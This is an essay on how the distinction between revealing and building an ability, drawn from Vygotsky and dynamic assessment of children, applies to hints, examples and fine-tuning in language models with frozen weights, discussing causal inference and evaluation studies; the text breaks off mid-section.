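# Revealing or building an ability: how the distinction changes for language models with frozen weights

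## Revealing and building an ability in human learners

When a learner fails a problem alone but solves it after getting some help, the help may have *revealed* an ability the learner already had or *built* one the learner lacked. Psychologists and teachers encountered this ambiguity when testing schoolchildren. People who test AI language models now face it too, when a model fails a question as first asked but answers it after a hint or a little more training.

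Suppose a seven-year-old girl is shown a row of coloured shapes with an empty box at the end, and she gives the wrong answer when asked what belongs in the box. Her teacher tells her to look at what changes along the row and what does not, and she then answers correctly. Her correct answer is consistent with two explanations. The hint contained nothing about this particular row, so she may have had a *latent ability*, one that is present but does not show in unaided performance. But the hint did contain a method, going through the row feature by feature, and she may never have thought of doing that before.

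### The zone of proximal development

Mental tests in the early twentieth century measured only what a child could solve alone. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought teachers also needed to know what the child could solve with help. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017, translated by Stanley Mitchell), he imagines two children with a mental age of seven, meaning that each solves alone what seven-year-olds typically solve. An examiner then helps both with leading questions, examples and demonstrations. With this help, one child solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other gets no further than the level of seven and a half.

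Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and what the child can do under guidance the *zone of proximal development*. It is two years wide for the child who reached nine and six months wide for the other. An older English version of the text, Vygotsky (2024), in *The interaction between learning and development*, has different numbers (a mental age of eight, with help taking the children to twelve and to nine) and counts "more capable peers" as helpers alongside adults. It also allows the kind of help to vary. One experimenter might demonstrate the whole solution and ask the child to repeat it, while another might start the solution and let the child finish, or only ask leading questions. This makes it much harder to tell revealing from building, because a full demonstration can teach the child the ability that the test is meant to detect.

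Vygotsky had a reason for thinking that what a child does with help reflects something in the child. When a teacher solves an arithmetic problem on the board, a child who was stuck may grasp it instantly. If the teacher solves a problem in higher mathematics, the child will not understand it, no matter how often the child copies the solution. So success after help depends on what the learner already has. That seems right, but this could be a precondition for the ability rather than the ability itself.

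Vygotsky's metaphor for the zone of proximal development falls between the two accounts, that help reveals an ability and that help builds one. The zone holds functions that are still maturing, which he calls the "buds" of development as opposed to its "fruits". Help therefore has something to act on, but the ability is not yet fully formed. Elsewhere in the same text, he describes creating the zone as the essential characteristic of teaching, which makes the teacher sound much more like a builder.

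Vygotsky also predicted that a child will do tomorrow on her own what she does today with help. As evidence he cites the American researcher Dorothea McCarthy, who found that children could do independently at five to seven what they could do only under guidance or in groups at three to five. This finding supports using helped performance to predict later independent performance. It is weaker evidence that the ability was already there at three, because the children had two years of growth and teaching in between.

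### A test with help in the middle

Later psychologists turned the idea into a family of procedures called dynamic assessment, in which instruction and feedback are part of the test. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, contrast it with the ordinary intelligence test, in which help from the examiner introduces error into the measurement. In a common design, the examiner tests the learner, gives help, and then tests the learner again.

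Touw, Vogelaar and colleagues (2019), in *Using electronic technology in the dynamic testing of young primary school children*, ran one on tablets with 164 children in the Netherlands, just under eight years old on average. Each child had five weekly sessions of about half an hour. The first was a standard reasoning test. The researchers paired children with similar scores on it, then randomly assigned them to training or a control group. The pre-test followed, with eighteen rows of geometric figures like the one that stumped the girl above. Along a row, the figures could change in shape, colour, size, number and position, each on its own cycle. The child dragged an answer into the empty box and got no feedback on whether it was right.

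Help came in the third and fourth sessions, on six new rows each time, the harder ones first. A right answer earned praise. A wrong one set off a fixed ladder of prompts, with a new rung after each further mistake:

1. Look at the row again and think what you have to do to complete it.
2. Look at what changes and what does not, and check shape, colour, size, number and place.
3. The tablet points out the features that change in this row.
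4. The tablet marks the parts of the child's answer that are wrong and, if the next attempt fails as well, shows the solution.

The fifth session was a retest without feedback, on eighteen new rows constructed like the old ones. The trained children's average score rose from 7.65 correct to 10.70. The control children, who had spent the two middle sessions on mazes and dot-to-dot puzzles, went from 7.50 to 7.87.

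The prompts had an effect, but it varied greatly between rows. On one row, where shape, colour and position changed on three different cycles, the share of trained children with the right answer rose from 26 to 73 per cent. On another, where all five features changed, the share was 1 per cent both before and after training. This is roughly what one would expect from Vygotsky's remark about higher mathematics.

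Training also changed how the children ranked relative to one another. In the control group, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.74, so a child who did well the first time tended to do well again. The correlation was only 0.35 among the trained children. The retest had about the same internal consistency in both groups, so noisier scores are unlikely to fully explain the difference. Children who perform similarly when they work alone seem to respond differently to the same help.

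### The signs of revealing and building

Testers most directly score the amount of help a child needs. A prompt general enough to fit any problem of the same kind doesn't contain the answer, so a child who needs only that prompt must work out the rest herself, while a child who has to be shown the solution has supplied very little. *Static and Dynamic Assessment of Intelligence in ADHD Subtypes* gives five points for a problem solved with one aid, down to one point for a problem that took five aids. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025) goes further and tries out a test that consists only of training, scored on the number and type of hints.

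In the tablet study, trained children who needed fewer prompts tended to do better on school tests of mathematics and reading, though the reading result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The number of prompts was not linked to spelling scores, and pre-test and post-test scores predicted none of the three. It is less clear what needing fewer prompts means. *Gifted and Average-Ability Children’s Potential for Solving Analogy Items* (Vogelaar, Sweijen and Resing, 2019) gave seven- and eight-year-olds a similar series of prompts, ending in step-by-step modelling of the answer. The gifted children needed fewer prompts than the others and scored higher before and after, but both groups improved by a similar amount. If needing few prompts meant that a child had a hidden ability that was easy to reveal, one might have expected the gifted children to improve more.

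Testers also check whether the gain lasts after the help ends, because a child who was only following instructions should fall back without them. In the tablet study, the trained children still had their gain when they were retested about a week later. A lasting gain is stronger evidence that a child no longer depends on help than it is about whether training built the ability or revealed it. She may have learned a method and kept it. Or she may already have had the method but been put off by strange material or an early failure, difficulties that Elliott and colleagues say ordinary testing does not easily address. If training helps her past them, that gain would last too.

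Carry-over to new problems also helps show whether a learner has memorised an answer or found a rule, because only a rule works on every row of that kind. The retest rows in the tablet study were new but followed the same recipe, so they tested only carry-over to very similar problems. *Dynamic testing and transfer* (Resing, Bakker and colleagues, 2016) went further by having 104 children not only solve analogy problems but also construct new ones, which is hard to do by copying.

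Wide carry-over after a very small hint is probably the best evidence this kind of testing can give that an ability was revealed, because a sentence or two is too short to teach a general skill. After weeks of teaching, wide carry-over could equally mean that the ability was built. In practice the carry-over has often been narrow. Elliott and colleagues report that where training improved children's underlying thinking skills in the laboratory, the gains tended not to transfer meaningfully to the classroom. They also cite a review of fifty studies of such teaching, which found few of the programmes effective. This looks more like building a local skill than revealing a general ability to reason.

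### Why people are hard to read

Every trial changes the learner. The pre-test gives her practice, and she carries what she learns from each prompt on the first training row into the second. *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence* shows that the amount of help people need can change during a test. In the study, 23 people took English reading tests at two levels of difficulty. They tended to solve later items on the easier test with less explicit prompts, but needed more explicit prompts as the harder test went on.

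Children also receive the hints in a fixed order, so a child who succeeds after the third prompt has already heard the first two. She may have needed only the third, or only another try and the knowledge that her first answer was wrong. The first prompt on the tablet, which tells the child to look again, offers little more than that. The examiner can't test these possibilities because he can't return the child to the state she was in before the first hint.

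There is also no untrained copy of the girl to compare her with. A control group shows what happens on average without training, which is enough to establish that the prompts in the tablet study worked, but not to determine what this girl would have done without them. Her partner in the control group is a rough stand-in, since scores on the test that Touw and colleagues used for pairing correlated at only 0.53 with scores on the rows.

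This makes claims of latent ability difficult to refute. Elliott and colleagues describe an imaginary pupil, Olivia, who does badly at school but shows much untapped potential in a dynamic assessment. If her schooling stays the same, she will probably go on doing badly, and the prediction will fail. That failure could mean that she lacked the potential or that nothing at school drew on it. Elliott and colleagues also complain that their field has treated "learning potential", "trainability" and "cognitive modifiability" as synonyms, although testing each would need rather different evidence. "Potential" sounds like something a child already has, while "modifiability" suggests that a teacher can change her.

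### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The computation depends on numbers called *weights*, typically billions of them. During training, an algorithm runs the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then usually keep the weights fixed, or *frozen*, while people use the model.

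The text the model reads at a given moment is its *context*: the user's question, any instructions, and whatever the model itself has written so far. In shorthand, the model computes

p(next token | context, weights)

which reads "the probability of the next token, given the context and the weights". Help can enter at either place. *In-context help* changes the context. The teacher's advice to look at what changes and what does not, typed above the problem, is help of this kind, and so are a few solved examples. The weights are the same numbers before, during and after. If the user opens a fresh conversation and leaves the hint out, nothing of it remains, unless some other part of the system has stored it and puts it back into the context.

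*Fine-tuning* is further training, for instance on a few hundred solved rows of shapes, that changes some or all of a model's weights. Its effects persist in every later conversation, even without a hint. Developers save weights as files, and each saved set is called a *checkpoint*. Anyone who has the file can use it to run identical copies of the model.

To produce an answer, the program usually picks the next token by *sampling*, a random draw in which more likely tokens come up more often, then adds that token to the context and draws again. The same checkpoint with the same context can therefore solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. A single failure is weak evidence that the ability is missing, as it was for the girl with the shapes, although here the model has not changed between attempts.

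Psychologists distinguish revealing an ability from building one by how much help a learner needs, how long the gain lasts and whether it carries over to new problems. These signs come from work with learners who remember their lessons. A hint does not change the weights of a frozen model, and an experimenter can return the model to the same starting point before each new hint. It is therefore unclear whether the same signs can distinguish revealing from building in such a model.

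## What changes when the learner can be reset and copied

To find out what a hint did for the girl with the shapes, a tester would need two results from her: one with the hint, and one on the same row at the same moment without it. She can only produce one of them. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He writes u for a unit, meaning whatever receives the treatment, t for the treatment and c for the control condition. Y(u, t) is the result the unit would give after the treatment, and Y(u, c) the result it would give after the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

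Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

and nobody can observe both terms. Holland's example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. Her school will never see how she would have done on the other.

Statisticians get around this by treating some subjects at random and comparing averages, as the researchers did in the tablet study. But an average can be a poor guide to any one child if the effects vary, and here they seem to have varied a lot. Training reshuffled the children's ranking, which would not have happened if it had added the same number of points to every score.

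Holland calls the alternative the scientific solution. It uses assumptions that let researchers substitute a unit at one time for the same unit at another time, or one unit for a different one.

### Holland's conditions

*Temporal stability* means that the result under the control condition does not depend on when the experimenter measures it. *Causal transience* means that the control condition and its test do not change the unit enough to affect its later result under the treatment. Where both hold, the experimenter can measure one unit without the treatment, then with it, and subtract the first result from the second. People make this comparison whenever they flick a light switch to see whether it works. *Unit homogeneity* means that two units would give the same result under the treatment, Y(u₁, t) = Y(u₂, t), and the same result under the control condition, Y(u₁, c) = Y(u₂, c). The experimenter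 can then treat one unit, leave the other untreated, and compare their results.

Holland thought careful laboratory work could make these assumptions plausible but never certain. With people they are not even plausible. The girl gets tired, remembers the row, and has no identical copy. Adults present the same problem. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) compares people with AI models at solving problems and grading solutions. It divides sixty problems into four separate sets so that no participant sees the same problem in two tasks and memory doesn't affect the results.

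A model with frozen weights comes much closer. Given the problem without a hint, it should produce the same probabilities on Friday as on Monday, and a fresh conversation retains nothing from the last one. The experimenter can give the hint first and run the unaided test afterwards, which wouldn't work with a child. As for homogeneity, the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains the fundamental problem of causal inference by noting that we generally lack identical replicas of a unit. Two copies of a checkpoint are identical replicas, which anyone can check by comparing the files bit by bit.

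Chance still affects the result. A single run either contains the hint or does not, and its random draws happen once. If the unit is the checkpoint facing a particular problem, the result of interest is a probability of success, which the experimenter estimates from many runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that such repetition is unusual, because people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment to get a second independent sample.

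An experimenter can also treat the single run as the unit and hold its random draws fixed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) did this to compare different models. The weights, the prompt and the sampler's random numbers together determine the output, so if two runs share the same prompt and random numbers, any difference between their outputs comes from the model. This cut the number of samples needed by up to 75 per cent. An experimenter could vary the hint instead of the model, although I expect the saving would be smaller once the hint makes the two answers diverge.

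### Fifty runs at each level of help

Suppose an experimenter types a row of shapes for a frozen model and uses four prompts from the tablet ladder. She starts 50 new conversations with no help, then 50 more for each prompt, giving only that prompt. The results below are invented.

| Help in the context | Correct out of 50 | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0–7% |
| Look at the row again | 2 | 1–13% |
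| Check shape, colour, size, number and place in turn | 31 | 48–74% |
| The features that change in this row | 34 | 54–79% |
| The full solution | 50 | 93–100% |

The textbook formula for such intervals, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails at the top and bottom of the table. With no successes, it gives an interval of zero width, as if failure were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small samples, including the Wilson interval, which I have used here. With no successes, the Wilson interval still allows for an unaided success rate of up to 7 per cent, or one attempt in fourteen, which matters a great deal when someone pools the attempts of many copies.

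The second prompt accounts for nearly all of the improvement, although it contains nothing about this row. Telling the model to look again doesn't detectably improve its score, and neither does the extra detail in the third prompt. The perfect score at the bottom shows only that the model can copy.

A child would go through these prompts once, from the vaguest to the most explicit, and stop at her first success. If the model did the same, with a fresh run at each step and the success rates in the table, it would stop after the second prompt about 60 per cent of the time and after the third about 25 per cent. It would need the full solution about 12 per cent of the time. A tester who scored it by the number of prompts could therefore give the same unchanged model any score from one to four. A real child's score is also a single draw, but memory and fatigue affect it too.

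The experimenter can also separate effects that the ladder combines. Four prompts can form 64 different sequences of one or more, and a child can go through only one of them. To see whether an earlier failure matters, the experimenter can paste a wrong answer and the first prompt above the second prompt, then compare the result with the response to the second prompt alone. To test whether any extra text would help, she can add an unrelated paragraph, such as one about the weather.

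Developers already use graded hints like these. *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a series of hints for a model that reads images and text. The first level points to the core concept, the next suggests a strategy, and the one after that names a theorem or formula. The developers treat the lowest level that yields a correct answer as the minimum information the model needs. As the invented example shows, that minimum will vary from run to run unless they sample each level many times.

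*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses help to train models on hard problems. The help is either a hint at one of five levels or a growing portion of a reference solution. When the whole solution is visible, the model's task is to verify it instead of completing it, which seems sensible because nothing is left to solve.

Real data also show why the repeated runs matter. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles that people had posted online, with the hints that some of them included and again without them. On the forty puzzles that had hints, removing them lowered the models' scores by 10.5 and 15 percentage points, or roughly four and six puzzles. Nearly all of the drop came from puzzles with two or more hints.

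The other 215 puzzles had no hints to remove, so their prompts were identical in both runs. Accuracy on them changed by at most 1.4 points, yet 9 to 13 puzzles flipped from right to wrong and 9 to 13 from wrong to right. If the forty hinted puzzles flipped equally often, about two would change in each direction by chance. The hints probably helped overall, but a single pair of runs can't show which puzzles they helped with.

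### Why a lasting gain stops being a sign

Write x for a problem, h for a hint and w for the frozen weights. A retest like the one in the tablet study then compares three probabilities:

- before the hint: p(correct | x, w)
- with the hint: p(correct | h, x, w)
- after the hint is gone: p(correct | x, w)

The first and last are the same expression. The lasting gain is therefore zero by construction, whatever the hint contained.

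One hint might remind the model to check the features of a row in turn, a method it could easily have picked up from the puzzles in its training text. Another might give the rules of a newly invented card game, after which the model has to find a legal move. The card rules clearly supplied something the model did not have, while the reminder may have supplied nothing new. Removing either hint returns the model to exactly where it began. The lack of a lasting gain therefore can't help to determine whether a hint revealed an ability or built one, because it has a probability of 1 under both explanations.

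Retesting a child without the hint is informative because the child may or may not have kept the improvement. When a model falls back to its earlier performance, the experimenter learns only that its weights were frozen. If the model's retest result really differed from its performance before the hint, something other than the weights must have changed. For example, an external memory might have put the hint back into the context.

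Fine-tuning has the opposite problem, because a tuned checkpoint keeps its gain for as long as somebody keeps the file, whether the training taught it a new skill or brought out an old one. How long a gain lasts depends on whether the experimenter put the help in the context or in the weights.

The other two signs still apply, with some changes. The amount of help can be measured as a curve of success rates, which is far better than counting the prompts one child needed. The test for carry-over changes slightly, because the girl can apply a method to a new row after her teacher has stopped talking, but the model needs the hint in its context again. The experimenter is therefore testing whether one fixed text helps with many problems.

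### Measuring a model's zone

Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, applied Vygotsky's idea to frozen models. Their help consists of eight solved examples placed above the question. Let y₀ be the model's answer to the question alone, y₁ its answer with the examples, F a function that scores answers and τ the score an answer must beat to count as acceptable. Each question then falls into one of three zones:

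- solved alone: F(y₀) > τ
- solved only with examples, which is the model's zone of proximal development: F(y₀) < τ and F(y₁) > τ
- not solved even with examples: F(y₀) < τ and F(y₁) < τ

This definition does not need a retest. It compares two conditions from the same starting state, which Vygotsky could not do with a child.

The experiments used eight of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Half of them had extra training to follow instructions. The models were tested on 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and 6,703 texts from EZStance, where the model must decide whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards something.

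The choice of examples makes a large difference. Cui and Sachan wanted the best help available, so for each question they gathered a pool of candidates, most of them similar to the question or its answer and some deliberately dissimilar. They then picked examples one at a time. Each new example cᵢ was the candidate that maximised

p(correct answer | c₁, …, cᵢ, question)

according to the model itself. With examples chosen like this, an 8-billion-weight model became competitive with the 70-billion-weight ones on GSM8K. KATE, an ordinary method that picks examples by their similarity to the question, fell short of this ideal by around 20 per cent on average over the two datasets.

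#### How far the zones overlap

Cui and Sachan measured the overlap between two models' zones by dividing the number of questions in both zones by the size of the smaller zone. On GSM8K, the average overlap was 0.84 for questions solved alone, 0.58 for questions solved only with examples and 0.42 for questions not solved at all. On EZStance, the averages were 0.70, 0.58 and 0.53. For one pair of models on GSM8K, the overlap for questions solved only with examples was just 0.21. Cui and Sachan conclude that each model has its own zone of proximal development, much as Vygotsky found that children who do equally well alone can differ once they get help.

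I think this is right, but the contrast between the zones is less striking than it looks. Even unrelated zones would overlap by chance, and on this measure the expected overlap is the larger zone's share of all questions. If one model solves 80 per cent of the questions alone, an overlap of 0.8 with the questions a weaker model solves alone is no evidence of similarity. Each model also answered each question only once per condition, so questions it can barely solve may have landed in the middle zone by luck.

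Cui and Sachan also trained a statistical model to predict success from the text of a question, without seeing the examples. It gives each language model an unaided skill θ and a skill at using examples θ′, and each question a difficulty d and two matching sets of traits, α and α′:

p(correct) = σ(θ·α − d + g × θ′·α′)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and g is 1 when the model gets examples and 0 when it doesn't. The formula's predictions of success with examples scored 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.66 on EZStance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So for mathematics, at least, much of the effect of giving examples depends on the model and the question, and less of it depends on which examples the model gets.

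The formula also separates how close a model is to solving a question without examples from how much the examples add. The two had weak to moderate positive correlations on GSM8K but a negative correlation on EZStance, where questions that looked hard without examples tended to gain the most from them. Being close to solving a question alone is therefore not a reliable sign that examples will help.

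#### Help that does harm

Some examples made models fail questions they had solved alone. With KATE's examples, these failures lowered accuracy by up to 14 per cent on GSM8K and 18 per cent on EZStance. For LLaMA-3-70B, the harm outweighed the benefit. The three zones don't capture this harm, because a question that a model solves alone stays in the first zone even if the model later fails it with examples. People testing children would rarely notice it either, since a child who gets the row right is praised and given no prompts. If help can hide an ability, failing with help is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

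#### The match with fine-tuning

Cui and Sachan then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K problems and tracked its training loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. Questions from the unsolved zone were the hardest to learn, followed by those from the middle zone and then those the model already solved. Starting with the questions that examples were predicted to help most worked better than training in a random order in most cases.

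This suggests that in-context help and fine-tuning run into the same difficulties. However, some of the match results from the method, because Cui and Sachan chose the examples to raise the probability of the correct answer, and training loss measures that same probability. A question whose correct answer already had a fairly high probability under the model would tend to do well on both.

#### Examples chosen with the answer in hand

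The helper in this study has access to the answer to the question it is helping with. Cui and Sachan call the measured zone a lower bound because better examples might exist outside their pool. That is true if the zone means every question the model can answer correctly given *some* set of examples. But if the zone is supposed to show what the model can work out with help, the measured zone could also be too large, because the choice of examples can give the answer away.

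EZStance has only three possible answers. If a helper knows that the right one is "against" and shows the model eight texts labelled "against", the model may repeat the label while making little use of the ninth text. Part of the candidate pool came from a search for similar *answers*, which makes this more likely. A whole mathematical solution is harder to leak, but the selection will still favour problems with nearly the same working. KATE selects examples without using the answer, so its shortfall of around 20 per cent probably includes both help that a better teacher could have given and help that requires knowing the answer.

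An experimenter could test this by choosing examples the same way, but to favour a particular wrong answer. If the model then gives that wrong answer about as often as it gave the right one, the examples are steering it. Doing this to a child would be unkind, and the result would be uninformative because she would remember the first round.

### Where the reset is imperfect

Fifty runs on one row reduce what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation between answers to the same question, but not data noise, which comes from having picked this row instead of another. To draw conclusions about rows of shapes in general, an experimenter also needs many rows. In Wang's example of two models on 164 programming problems, comparing the models on the same questions and averaging over several answers reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. An experimenter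 can pair hinted and unhinted runs of one model in the same way.

Even when sampling is switched off and the program always takes the most probable token, a server may give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times, with sampling off, for a short account of the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

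The texts differed because the server was also handling other people's requests. It processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), which is enough to change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the engineers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts came out the same. On a smaller model, an improved version of their fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

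Silent updates are a more serious problem because they break temporal stability outright. Most people reach a model through an endpoint, an address on a company's server, and never see the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 were in models whose weights anyone can download. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software.

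A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. In one case, the provider's public log confirmed that it had started sending requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. An experimenter who tested without the hint before the switch and with the hint after it would have attributed the difference between the two models to the hint.

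Experimenters can best protect against an update during the experiment by downloading the weights and running them on their own machine with fixed software. Where that isn't possible, they can mix hinted and unhinted runs in random order, so that an update affects both about equally.

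## Whether help in the prompt builds anything

No hint leaves a lasting gain in a model with frozen weights, so the lack of a lasting gain does not mean that the hint built nothing. Whether the help added something the model lacked is a separate question from whether the addition remains after the help is removed.

With people, the answers usually agree. Someone who learns a card game from a rule sheet will still know some of the rules when the sheet is back in the box, so a tester who finds nothing left has some reason to think that nothing went in. There are minor exceptions, such as a phone number that someone remembers just long enough to dial. In a frozen model, the two answers are independent:

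| | The gain ends when the help does | The gain stays |
|---|---|---|
| The help adds something new | The rules of an invented card game, in the prompt | Fine-tuning on those rules |
| The help adds nothing new | A reminder to use a familiar method | Fine-tuning that brings out an old skill |

Putting the card rules in the prompt is *temporary building*, because the rules give the model an ability it did not have, and that ability lasts only while they are in the context. This case is easy to classify because the rules state what to do. A prompt that contains only solved examples is harder to classify. Researchers call a model's improvement after reading such examples *in-context learning*, and they have disagreed for years about whether the model learns anything from them.

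### Picking out a known task

On one account, the examples in a prompt only indicate which familiar task the model should do. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts biographies well must infer from the first few words that the text is a biography. If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The model already connected names with nationalities, and the examples indicated that this was the connection to use.

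Xie and colleagues call such a pattern a concept. With a finite list of concepts, their formula is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over the concepts in the training text. Say a model starts out giving "name, then nationality" a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and each example fits this concept four times better than the alternatives. After three examples the odds are 4³ to 9, or about 7 to 1. However, a concept that starts at zero stays at zero after any number of examples. On this account, examples can reveal a task but cannot build one.

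Xie and colleagues tested the idea on small models, which they trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. The models predicted better with more and longer examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts outside the training data. The account predicts this failure, but training a small model on only five concepts would do little to teach it to handle a sixth.

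In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six real language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The prompts normally contained sixteen examples with correct labels, such as a film review marked "positive". When the researchers replaced these labels with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the models still did better than with no examples.

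Other changes lowered scores more. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered the scores of several of the models by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models had to produce the label themselves. So the examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were available, and how to lay out the answer. Using more than eight examples helped little, which also suggests that the models weren't working out a rule from the data.

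Min and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn new tasks from examples if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels. If learning also includes adapting to the format and the kind of text, they do learn.

These results show that correct labels are often unnecessary for a familiar task, just as someone who can already tell a good review from a bad one doesn't need the labels. This doesn't mean a model would ignore labels it needed. Random labels also sometimes hurt performance, lowering GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on one set of financial texts.

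### Learning a new mapping

An experimenter can test whether a model can learn from labels in the prompt by making them contradict what it learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were "negative" and bad ones "positive". They still scored the answers against the original labels, so a model unaffected by the flip should keep its high score, and one that uses the flipped labels should fall below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

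The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7 per cent, so it followed the new labels most of the time. Small models barely changed their answers. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to about the level of guessing.

In a second test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so prior knowledge of the labels could neither help nor interfere. This reduced accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM performed at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above chance with 540 billion.

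So the context supplied something the weights did not contain, since the model could not have learned from any training text that "foo" would mean "negative" in this prompt. But reversing its answers still relies on telling good reviews from bad, which the model could already do, so the only new information is one bit, that the labels are swapped. Large models also learned to sort lists of numbers into two groups separated by a linear boundary. This is better evidence of building, because the examples have to show where the boundary lies as well as what to call each side.

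Failing to follow flipped labels is also ambiguous. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, a 2026 paper, notes that an ideal model given false information would rely on what it has memorised. A model that keeps calling a good review "positive" may be unable to learn the new labels, or it may be treating them as mistakes. Wei and colleagues' results for instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, fit the second possibility. The tuning made PaLM better at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels, with the smallest version gaining 9.6 percentage points, but worse at following flipped labels. When every label was flipped, the untuned models' agreement with the original labels fell as low as 31 per cent, while the tuned models' agreement did not fall below chance.

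Size still seems to matter in newer experiments. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks. Given a few examples with flipped labels, none learned to apply the reversed meanings correctly. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) had already found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, even with as many examples as the tests allowed.

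### How the two accounts fit together

Later work makes the two theories look less opposed. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) separates identifying a family of tasks from learning within it. For example, a model may know from training that many prompts contain points on a straight line, y = wx, without knowing the slope w in the next prompt. A few examples show that the task is from the straight-line family, and further examples let the model estimate the slope. Part of the model's error comes from imperfect training, and another part can shrink only with more context. Tests with few examples therefore mainly measure identification, which may be one reason the labels mattered so little in Min and colleagues' experiments.

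A single model may have separate components for recognising a task and for learning one. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. It distinguishes heads that recognise the set of labels from heads that learn which text goes with which label. It predicts that when the labels are flipped, removing the learning heads will raise accuracy on the original task, while removing the recognition heads will have the same effect as with unflipped labels.

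How much a model learns from context also depends on its training. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) concludes that most of the image models it tested had learned to use the examples only to select a task from training, so new kinds of examples still led to outputs that suited the old tasks. The training had always presented the context in a fixed layout, so it did not reward these models for working out how the examples related to one another.

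*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* calls it "rather paradoxical" that models generalise to new tasks at all, because a model trained on a fixed number of tasks does best in training by treating each new prompt as one of those tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning as a learning procedure that a model acquires in training and then applies to data in its context. It points out that this procedure cannot work if the new tasks are totally unrelated to the old ones.

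Experiments on ordinary language models are unlikely to settle how much the context adds. Their results often conflict because they are sensitive to experimental settings, as *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) remarks. It is also hard to know what is missing from training data that includes much of the internet.

### A model that had never read a language

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, avoided this problem by training a model without any natural text. The model has about 300 million weights and reads single bytes, the units in which computers store text. They trained it on 150 billion bytes from randomly generated artificial systems.

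Each system is a network of 8 to 32 nodes. Every node holds a number between −1 and 1, which it updates from the numbers in a few other nodes using a randomly chosen formula and a little noise. At each step, the program converts eight of the numbers to ones and zeros, which make one byte. Some nodes update only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates long-range patterns like those in natural text. Every training sequence came from a new system, so the model could not do well by memorising old ones and had to infer each system's behaviour from earlier bytes in the same sequence.

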